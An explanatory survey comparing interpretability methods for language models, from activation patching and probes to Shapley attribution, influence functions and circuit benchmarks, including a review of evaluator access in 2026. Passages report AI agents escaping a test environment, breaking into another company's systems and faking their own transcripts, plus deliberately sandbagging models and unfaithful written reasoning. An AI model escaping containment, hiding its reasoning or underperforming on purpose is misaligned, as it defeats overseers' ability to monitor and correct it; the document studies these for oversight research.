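# Comparing and choosing interpretability methods: causal faithfulness, scalability, automation, access and compute cost

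## Interpretability methods and the five axes of comparison

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A large language model learns its procedure during training, rather than having it written by a programmer, and the result is a very large collection of numbers with no documentation. An interpretability method recovers some part of the procedure in a form that a person can use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard by which someone understands a network's decision-making when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

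The many interpretability methods do not all explain the same thing. They also differ along five axes: causal faithfulness, scalability, automation, access and compute cost. Comparing them requires a rough understanding of the network itself.

### Inside a transformer

Most current methods target the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words, and its basic training task is next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, which token most probably follows? (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) has a longer account for non-specialists.)

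The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, which handles one position at a time. Each of the attention block's several heads computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, often called a feed-forward network) block multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Leaving aside some rescaling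 steps, if x is the stream that enters a layer, the attention block produces x′ = x + Attention(x), and the MLP block then produces x′ + MLP(x′), which enters the next layer.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Every block only adds to the stream, so the logits are a sum of separate contributions from each head, each MLP block and the original token vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its account on this decomposition. However, the decomposition captures only direct contributions, and a head that adds almost nothing to the right answer's logit may still matter a great deal because a later block depends on its output.

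An activation is the vector of numbers that a part of the network produces while processing an input. A forward pass is one run of the network from tokens to logits. A backward pass runs in the opposite direction and computes gradients, which are the rates at which one chosen output number changes as each activation changes. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every activation, and the methods that need the least compute depend on this.

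A single neuron usually does not stand for one concept. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and real neurons often respond to similarly unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in activation space, which is a mixture of many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many mixtures. This works because only a few concepts are active on a given input and because the directions are nearly orthogonal, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them. The clearest demonstrations come from toy models with synthetic data, but Ferrando and colleagues also report evidence from the early layers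 of a real language model.

Superposition makes concepts harder to find. Researchers can check every neuron in turn, but they can't check every direction because there are infinitely many. To find the right directions, they have to guess what to look for or do an additional round of training. A direction or other unit that stands for one concept is usually called a feature.

### The families of methods

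Some methods do not require looking inside the network. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it requires only access to the text. This reasoning is useful for monitoring, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) lists several earlier studies in which it did not match how the model reached its decision. Input attribution scores each input token's influence on the output, either from gradients or by removing the token and running the model again. Training-data attribution tries to identify which training examples pushed the model towards that output.

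Other methods read activations without altering them. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict whether a concept is present. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Vocabulary projection, whose best-known version is the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate residual stream state by the final matrix to get the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

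In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation with the value it takes on a counterfactual input, which differs from the original in a chosen respect, and measures how the output changes. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, swapping a single MLP output flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or a value from another input. Researchers can repeat such tests over many components to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections meant to account for one behaviour. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in an activation play the role of a variable the researcher has named, then patches only that part of the activation.

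Sparse dictionaries are one way to deal with superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A person or a language model then has to label the features. Researchers can link these features into an attribution graph, which maps how they influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

Steering is used primarily to change a model's behaviour and secondarily to explain it. The user adds a steering vector to the model's activations during a run. For example, subtracting a "positive sentiment" direction can be enough to make a model write negative text.

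The newest family is activation-to-text decoders, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations or answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the decoder takes activations at placeholder positions in its prompt, followed by an ordinary question. The decoder is typically a copy of the model under study with a small trained adapter. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), the original training set held about one million constructed examples, each pairing saved activations with a desired output. The decoder's answers can be wrong or incomplete. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what the decoder puts into words, and a concept can be present in the activation but missing from the answer. The decoder can also report something the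 activation does not contain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes prose explanations as particularly prone to confabulation, since many plausible stories fit any behaviour after the fact.

### Five things to measure

Causal faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names what actually produces the behaviour. The way to measure it is agreement under intervention: the explanation implies that changing some part of the model will change the output in a certain way, so someone makes the change and compares. Mueller and colleagues give a case where this matters. A model refuses a request. Perhaps an internal concept of toxicity led to the refusal, or perhaps the mere mention of a demographic group did. Both stories may fit every refusal on record, and they predict different things about new requests. Intervening on the toxicity concept while leaving the rest alone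 can tell them apart. (How to turn the comparison into a score depends on whether the explanation is a circuit, a direction or a sentence.)

Scalability is how a method's quality and resource use change with model size, prompt length and task difficulty. A good result on one small model doesn't show how well a method scales. Published results tend to leave out task difficulty. Sharkey and colleagues criticise "streetlight interpretability", the habit of choosing tasks because they are simple to define and study, which makes circuit discovery look easier than it is for an arbitrary behaviour.

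Automation is best measured in human hours per finding, including preparation and interpretation, because a method that runs in seconds can still take a researcher a month. In circuit discovery, software can find the relevant subgraph, but a person traditionally designs the prompts and counterfactual inputs beforehand and works out afterwards what each part does. Sharkey and colleagues (2025) described that last stage as a loop of intuition, hypothesis and custom experiment.

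Access is what the user must be able to read or write. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, while white-box access extends to activations, gradients or weights. White-box access can be read-only, which is enough to train a probe on saved activations but not to do patching, which requires overwriting an activation during a run.

Compute cost can be measured in passes, training tokens and memory. Exact patching takes a separate forward pass for every component, so a search over 1,000 heads takes 1,000 patched runs for each pair of prompts. Other methods need a trained tool before they can be used. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained an activation oracle for a 27-billion-parameter model in 4,500 steps of 64 examples, or about 22.6 million tokens. This training happens once, so the training compute per question falls as the user asks more questions.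 Gradient methods need extra memory because a backward pass has to keep intermediate results that a plain forward pass can discard. A model that fits on a machine for ordinary use may therefore not fit for a gradient method.

### A cheap method that scales badly

Scalability and compute cost are separate axes, as attribution patching shows. This method uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would find, for all components at once. Let M be the output score of interest, a an activation, and a + δ its value on the counterfactual input. Activation patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a) by running the altered model. Attribution patching instead multiplies the gradient of M at a by δ, which assumes that M changes linearly with the activation. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of model size, though each pass takes more compute in a larger model.

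*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tests the accuracy of the estimates by comparing them with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. The paper also tests its own variant, RelP, which replaces the gradient with coefficients from a set of propagation rules and needs the same three passes. The table gives the correlation with real patching for two Qwen2-family models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

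| Part of the model | Attribution patching, 0.5B | Attribution patching, 7B | RelP, 0.5B | RelP, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.684 | 0.230 | 0.922 | 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.933 | 0.395 | 0.965 | 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.717 | 0.471 | 0.981 | 0.622 |

On the larger model, attribution patching still takes three passes, but it estimates effects in the residual stream poorly. RelP is more accurate there, though its accuracy also drops considerably.

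Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and size is clearly not the only factor. In the same experiment, the residual-stream figure changed little across three sizes of the older GPT-2 (0.753, 0.671, 0.740), while the figure for attention outputs fell from 0.979 in the smallest to 0.461 in the largest. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) used a different measure, the average error on the five most important components as a share of the range of true effects. On a similar task, the error was 22% for a model with 410 million parameters and 20% for one with 8 billion. Switching the larger model to a factual-recall task raised it to 53%. The paper traces most of the error to nonlinearities downstream of the patched component, which would explain why the error depends on the task as well as the model.

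*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares both methods on two models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The correlation between the methods' results was 0.946 for one model and 0.089 for the other, and the latter is indistinguishable from no correlation. Before relying on the estimate, a user should compare it with real patching on a sample from their own model and task.

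### Four kinds of question

How much each axis matters depends on what the user wants to know. Mueller and colleagues conclude that every unit of analysis has advantages and drawbacks, and that the best choice depends on the goal. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish finding the role of a given component from finding the components that fill a given role, and Zhang and colleagues separate methods that locate from methods that steer. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of question, and a model that refuses harmless requests can illustrate all of them.

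A user may only want to know which components produce the behaviour, such as the layers or heads that cause the refusal. Mueller and colleagues think an exhaustive patching search over ordinary components may be enough for this, since the user does not need to know how the components produce the behaviour.

A user may instead start with a concept, such as toxicity, and ask whether and how the model represents and uses it. A probe gives evidence about whether the model represents the concept, but only an intervention such as DAS gives evidence about whether the model uses it. The weakness of this approach is that the user has to anticipate the mechanism, and a failed test does not show which other mechanism to try.

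Detecting or changing a behaviour is an engineering problem, and a shallower explanation can be enough. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a monitor can be useful even if it can't distinguish features that only recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, because it flags both. Ferrando and colleagues describe work in which researchers stopped a model refusing without needing a circuit. They averaged the model's activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, took the difference as a "refusal direction", and removed that direction from every component's output. Mueller and colleagues also cite evidence that the locations causal tests identify are not the best places to edit.

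Finally, the user may have no hypothesis and want to know what is happening inside the model. Research on a model trained to play the board game Othello shows why this case needs its own methods. Researchers first looked for an internal board that recorded black and white pieces. Later work found that the representation switches with every turn, recording which pieces belong to the current player and which to the opponent. Methods that need no prior guess, especially sparse autoencoders, can find candidate features that nobody thought to test. Their results are largely correlational and laborious to label, so a feature found this way is a new hypothesis, and the user still has to intervene on it to test whether the model uses it.

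## Checking which methods the available access allows

Limited access can rule out a method before the user considers its other strengths and weaknesses. For example, someone who can only use a model through a commercial chat service can't patch its activations, even if patching would suit the question well. The table is ordered from access that every user has to access that developers rarely grant.

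| Access | Methods that a user can add |
|---|---|
| Text only | Reading answers and written reasoning; LIME and Shapley-value attribution by repeated sampling |
| Output probabilities | The same attributions with far fewer queries |
| Read-only activations | Probes; ready-made SAEs and activation-to-text decoders |
| Gradients | Gradient-based input attribution; attribution patching |
| Writing to activations | Activation patching, ablation, steering; DAS if gradients are available too |
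| Weights | All of the above on the user's own hardware; comparing versions of a model |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model to reveal abilities it withholds |
| Training data | Searching the data; influence estimates if gradients are available too |

The levels don't always come in this order. A company can sell fine-tuning as a service while keeping the weights private, or release the weights but withhold the training data.

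### Scoring the words of a prompt

A user with only text access can still run experiments by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and Shapley-value attribution use the results to score each prompt word's effect on the answer.

Suppose a model refuses a harmless request of n words. To apply LIME, the user makes many copies of the request with random words deleted. A list z of ones and zeros records which words each copy still contains, and f(z) is the model's probability of refusing that copy. The user then fits a linear formula,

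g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ,

by choosing the weights that make the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over all copies as small as possible. The factor π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original, and most versions add a penalty that pushes unimportant weights to zero. The weight wᵢ is the attribution for word i. All this assumes that the effects of separate words roughly add up near the original prompt. They may not, for instance if the model refuses only when two particular words appear together. The results can also change with the choice of π or with a new random draw of copies.

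Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Here the players are the words, N is the full set of them, and v(S) is the probability of refusal when only the words in the set S remain. The value for word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i. The last bracket is the change from adding word i to S. The factor in front makes φᵢ the average of that change over all n! orders in which the words could arrive, and the values for all the words add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the full prompt and an empty one.

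For example, a model might rate sentiment as 0 for an empty text, −0.2 for "not", 0.8 for "good" and −0.6 for "not good". If "not" is added first, it contributes −0.2 and "good" contributes −0.4. If "good" is added first, it contributes 0.8 and "not" contributes −1.4. Averaging over both orders gives −0.8 for "not" and 0.2 for "good". The score for "good" is positive even though adding it after "not" lowers the rating, because one number per word can't express how the words interact.

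Exact Shapley values require v(S) for every subset of the words, and n words have 2ⁿ subsets. A 20-word request therefore takes 1,048,576 prompts, and a 30-word one takes more than a billion. In practice the user samples random orders, adds the words one at a time in each order, and averages the change each word makes. Two hundred orders of a 20-word request take at most 4,200 prompts. The average is unbiased and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, but estimating a word's effect takes many more orders if it depends heavily on the neighbouring words than if it is steady.

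However many samples you take, you still have to decide what it means for a word to be missing. Deleting most of a request leaves fragments that no real user would type. Filling the gaps with words drawn at random from other texts assumes that words occur independently, which is false. Both methods therefore partly measure how the model handles strange prompts.

A text-only user sees one sampled answer at a time, so they also have to estimate probabilities by sampling repeatedly. With 50 answers per prompt, an estimate near one half has a standard error of about 0.07, and covering 4,200 prompts takes 210,000 queries. A service that returns token probabilities avoids nearly all of these queries when the behaviour shows up in a single token, such as "yes" or "no". A refusal can begin in many ways, so measuring refusals still requires sampling, unless the user settles for the probability of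 a typical opening.

LIME and Shapley values involve real interventions, but only on the prompt. The results may show that a phrase caused a refusal, but not how the model got from the phrase to the refusal.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Text access can cover only the final answer or also the reasoning that the model writes before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measures how much the reasoning adds. The experiment put misleading hints into questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models and examined 10,506 cases in which the hint influenced the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who reads only the answers would therefore see the hint acknowledged in about a third of the cases, compared with about 88% for someone who also reads the reasoning.

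Those averages are a poor guide to any particular model, because results vary widely between models and between types of hint. The test is also easier than a real investigation, because the researchers planted the hint and knew what to look for, whereas an auditor has to find an influence without being told what it is.

Models may also tamper with their own transcripts. In July 2026, AI agents that were running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the evidence available to the investigators. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to fake or delete their transcripts because they believed a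 scorer would read them. METR found small successful fakes in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. It also could not check the transcripts by questioning the main model, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

Written reasoning is still a good source of leads for anyone with text access. Henry also reports OpenAI's estimate that its current reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But written reasoning that looks harmless is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

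### Reading and changing activations

A user with read-only access to activations can train probes, and can apply an SAE or an activation-to-text decoder if someone has already trained one for the same model and layer. The logit lens also needs the model's unembedding matrix. Activations take up a lot of space, so it helps to decide early which layers and token positions to request. In a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, storing the stream after every layer at two bytes per number takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for a million tokens.

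With access to gradients, a user can estimate how much each input token affects the output by multiplying the token's vector by its gradient. This takes one forward and one backward pass instead of thousands of queries. Attribution patching uses gradients similarly to estimate the effects of internal components. These estimates need to be checked against real patching, so a user who negotiates for gradients should also ask to overwrite at least a sample of activations.

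Write access allows causal tests inside the model. Henry describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said that it might be facing a test. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the activations that seemed to represent this suspicion and steered the model away from them. Steering with some of those directions produced misaligned actions in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though most settings stayed between 0 and 5%. Steering along random directions had no such effect. Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even if that interpretation is wrong, an evaluator with only text access would have recorded no misbehaviour and could not have run the steering experiment.

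### Weights, fine-tuning and training data

A user who holds the weights can use any of these methods without permission, but needs enough hardware to run them. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and therefore the model being studied, but it is still useful for finding abilities the model has but doesn't show.

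Access to the training data makes it possible to ask which examples taught the model a behaviour. The standard approach, the influence function, estimates how an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Let θ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training set, and L(z, θ) the loss on example z. Giving z a small extra weight ε shifts the minimum by approximately −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. For an output score f(θ), such as the log-probability of a particular answer, the influence of z is then

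I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Setting ε to −1/N, where N is now the number of training examples, gives an estimate of what would happen without z.

The user needs the candidate examples and the gradients for the output and for each example. H has a row and a column for each parameter, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a 7-billion-parameter model, so practical versions replace it with a crude approximation. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers normally stop training a large language model before that. A simpler variant leaves out H and adds up the products of the two gradients at several checkpoints, so it requires copies of the model saved during training. Retraining the model without the examples and comparing the results is the direct test, but it is rarely affordable at this scale. Even a correct result identifies only the source of a behaviour, not its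 mechanism. That is enough for some investigations, though a text search through the data may find the source first.

### An auditing game at two levels of access

More access gives the user more methods. Researchers can test whether it also produces better conclusions with an auditing game, in which one team builds models with a hidden property and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) drew on an earlier game by Marks and colleagues (2025) and made it harder by adding innocent models designed to raise false alarms.

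Sandbagging means concealing one's true capabilities during an evaluation. The red team trained five models, two of which performed at least 10 percentage points worse on some task unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give any of the models distracting habits such as switching languages or piling up double negatives. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging. It worked in two phases on the same five models:

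| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Reading transcripts, varying prompts, probing activations for deception | Fine-tuning, on up to 16 correct demonstrations of a task |
| Time limit | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In phase one, the blue team missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three benign ones. It classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas calling every model benign would have got three right. It made these errors mainly because it relied on transcripts and prompting, and the models' distracting habits looked suspicious. The probes did better than the text-based methods, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But double negatives also triggered them, and the team struggled to calibrate them or tell what they were responding to, so it did not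 know when to trust their results.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the evaluation task was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model, and exposed the one that the blue team had missed. It also sometimes improved benign models, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity hardly matters to a developer who only wants an accurate capability score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing sandbagging but are more cautious about using it for detection.

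The game is weak evidence for ranking levels of access. It had only one blue team, which had already spent up to 160 hours on the same models by phase two, so the gain from fine-tuning can't be separated from the gain from experience. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, which left no written reasoning to catch, and password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers, and did not find strong evidence that SAEs would have changed the result. The game does show that a team can have the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, use a sensible probe on them and still reach the wrong conclusion about most of the models.

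### Working round missing access

A user who can't access a closed model's internals may study an open-weight model instead. This assumes that the two models work alike in the relevant respect. Similar answers don't establish this, because different procedures can produce the same output. Henry suggests a variant called a sidecar, in which a smaller open-weight model processes the same inputs as the closed one and the user reads the smaller model's activations. The sidecar could plausibly flag a conversation about malware, because the evidence is in the text that both models receive. It would miss a plan that the closed model formed but never wrote down.

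Researchers can also plant the behaviour in an open-weight model, as Taylor and colleagues did with Llama 3.3 70B. Knowing the right answer makes it much easier to test a method, but they have to assume that planted behaviour resembles the kind that arises by accident.

Sometimes a model's weights are public but the user lacks the hardware to run it. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents two tools for this case. NNsight is a programming library for specifying which activations to read or replace. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs the experiment on its own copy of the model and returns the results. The host must offer the right model and permit the operation. The hosted copy must also match the one under study, since a compressed version may have somewhat different activations. A closed model can't be studied this way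 unless its developer runs a similar service.

### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

Evaluators can negotiate for more access than the public gets. For most of 2026, much of this extra access was to text. *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In September, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, for which it had 10 business days of query access with visible reasoning. The evaluation relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

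Evaluators also need access to the right version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Full white-box access to the released weights would not have solved this problem.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Sizov (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian report titled *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, including information about model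 architectures. This could particularly affect interpretability findings, because an explanation that names layers and components may reveal the architecture.

The public sees much less than the evaluators do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders are therefore less able to check its evidence than that of a lighter, less informed review from the same autumn, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Its older terms let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic redacted nothing.

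OpenAI followed in November with four agreements, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and on announcements by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
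|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints; records of training, evaluation and monitoring |
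| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; a handful of models with raw chains of thought, transcripts, selected evaluations |

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated job is to analyse model internals. The other three agreements centre on outputs, records and documents. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they go primarily to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

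OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its pilot is not comparable to that. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

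Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and it will report which requests OpenAI granted or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether Transluce relied on text because text suited the question or because it could get nothing else.

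## Testing whether an explanation is causally faithful

Activation patching is the basic test of causal faithfulness, and most faithfulness scores summarise the results of many patches. However, a wrong explanation can still score highly.

### Activation patching step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to find the parts of a model that recall where a landmark is. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a test with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". In full, it goes like this:

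1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store the activation of one component, such as the output of an attention head.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered value.
4. Compare the logits from the two Colosseum runs.

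If patching a component makes "Paris" more likely than "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location. Most components have smaller effects, so researchers usually measure the change in the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". This difference is the logarithm of the odds in favour of "Rome". If it falls from 3 to 1, the odds fall from about 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, and the patch has removed two thirds of the difference. Removing 100% would produce a tie, and a negative percentage means the patch strengthened the original answer.

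Counting how often the answer flips is simpler, but it misses components that each contribute only part of an effect. If three heads each supply a third of the evidence for "Rome", patching any one of them may never flip the answer. A small effect also doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant, because backup components sometimes take over its function when it is patched.

The result also depends on the counterfactual prompt. Much of the research on patching uses indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must name the recipient in sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to". If the counterfactual swaps the order of the first two names, the patch tests how the model uses their positions. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if it replaces a name with a random one, the patch tests how the model chooses the right name over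 a random name. The original and counterfactual prompts should therefore differ only in what the researcher wants to test.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual replacement

An ablation needs no particular second prompt, but the researcher still has to write some value in place of the activation.

| Replacement | Value written in | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Later layers treat zero as "no information", although they may never receive it in normal use |
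| Mean | The average over many prompts | The average is neutral, although perhaps no prompt produces it |
| Counterfactual, or resampling | The value from another prompt | The value still makes sense next to activations from the original prompt |

The choice can reverse a conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effect also appeared on rephrased questions and on ten new ones. This is a good result by the usual standards, and a researcher might have concluded that these neurons store capitals.

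But when Yavuz replaced the same neurons' activations with their averages, or with their values from other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that later layers rely on, and there was no sign that it had removed anything about a particular city. The comparison with random neurons couldn't reveal this, because it shows only that the chosen neurons matter more than most.

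Zero ablation correctly showed that the model needs these neurons. Resampling from other capital questions tests only whether the neurons distinguish one capital question from another, so it would miss a signal that all such questions share. Running both tests takes little compute and shows in which of these ways a component matters.

Mueller and colleagues favour counterfactual replacement because it only gives the component values that it takes on some input. The model's overall state may still be unrealistic, since the patched run combines activations from two prompts, and those activations may never occur together on a single input.

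### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit, the researcher leaves its components and connections alone and replaces everything else. A good circuit should keep the behaviour going. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) scores this as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the average logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the counterfactual. N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else replaced, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything replaced. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the full model's logit difference scores 1.

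Larger circuits usually score better, so a method could look good just by returning a large one. MIB therefore has each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plots f against the proportion k that the circuit keeps. It then computes two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best.

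An invented example with three circuit sizes shows how they differ. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3, and replacing everything changes it to −3 because the model then answers the counterfactual prompt. The denominator of f is 3 − (−3) = 6.

| Connections kept | m | f | Distance of f from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (empty circuit) | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
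| 100% | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The 60% circuit scores above 1 because it leaves out some components that push against the right answer. Joining the points with straight lines and adding up the pieces gives

CPR = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.98

CMD = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.18.

If the 60% circuit had scored exactly 1, CPR would have dropped to 0.90, a worse score, and CMD to 0.10, a better one. CPR suits someone who wants the components that help the model with a task, while CMD suits someone who wants the whole procedure, including the components that hurt performance. An explanation of why a model refuses harmless requests, for example, should include the components that make refusal less likely.

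### Testing a named variable

A circuit score doesn't measure what the components compute. To test a claim that part of the model stores a particular variable, a researcher can write the explanation as a small algorithm, make the same change to that variable in the algorithm and the model, and compare their outputs.

MIB uses two-digit addition as an example. The hypothesis is that the model adds the units, stores whether to carry a one, and uses that when it adds the tens. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If this algorithm runs on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, the units digit is still 2, but the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer is 32.

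The researcher then runs the model on 30 + 47, stores the features that supposedly hold the carry, and writes them into the run on 17 + 25. If the model answers 32, the trial counts as a success. An answer of 42 would suggest the features don't control the carry, and 77 would suggest they hold the whole answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of prompt pairs on which the algorithm and the model agree. Distributed alignment search is one way to find candidate features.

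The score's usefulness depends on the pairs. If the counterfactual is 38 + 14, both sums carry a one, so the expected answer stays at 42 and even features that do nothing would pass. MIB also drops every pair in which the model gets either sum wrong without intervention, so a high score is not evidence that the explanation accounts for the model's mistakes.

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tests the same kind of hypothesis by making swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true. Here it would replace the carry features with those from 38 + 14 and check whether the model still answers 42. In a comparison on the Alignment Forum, Erik Jenner and colleagues show that the two tests can disagree.

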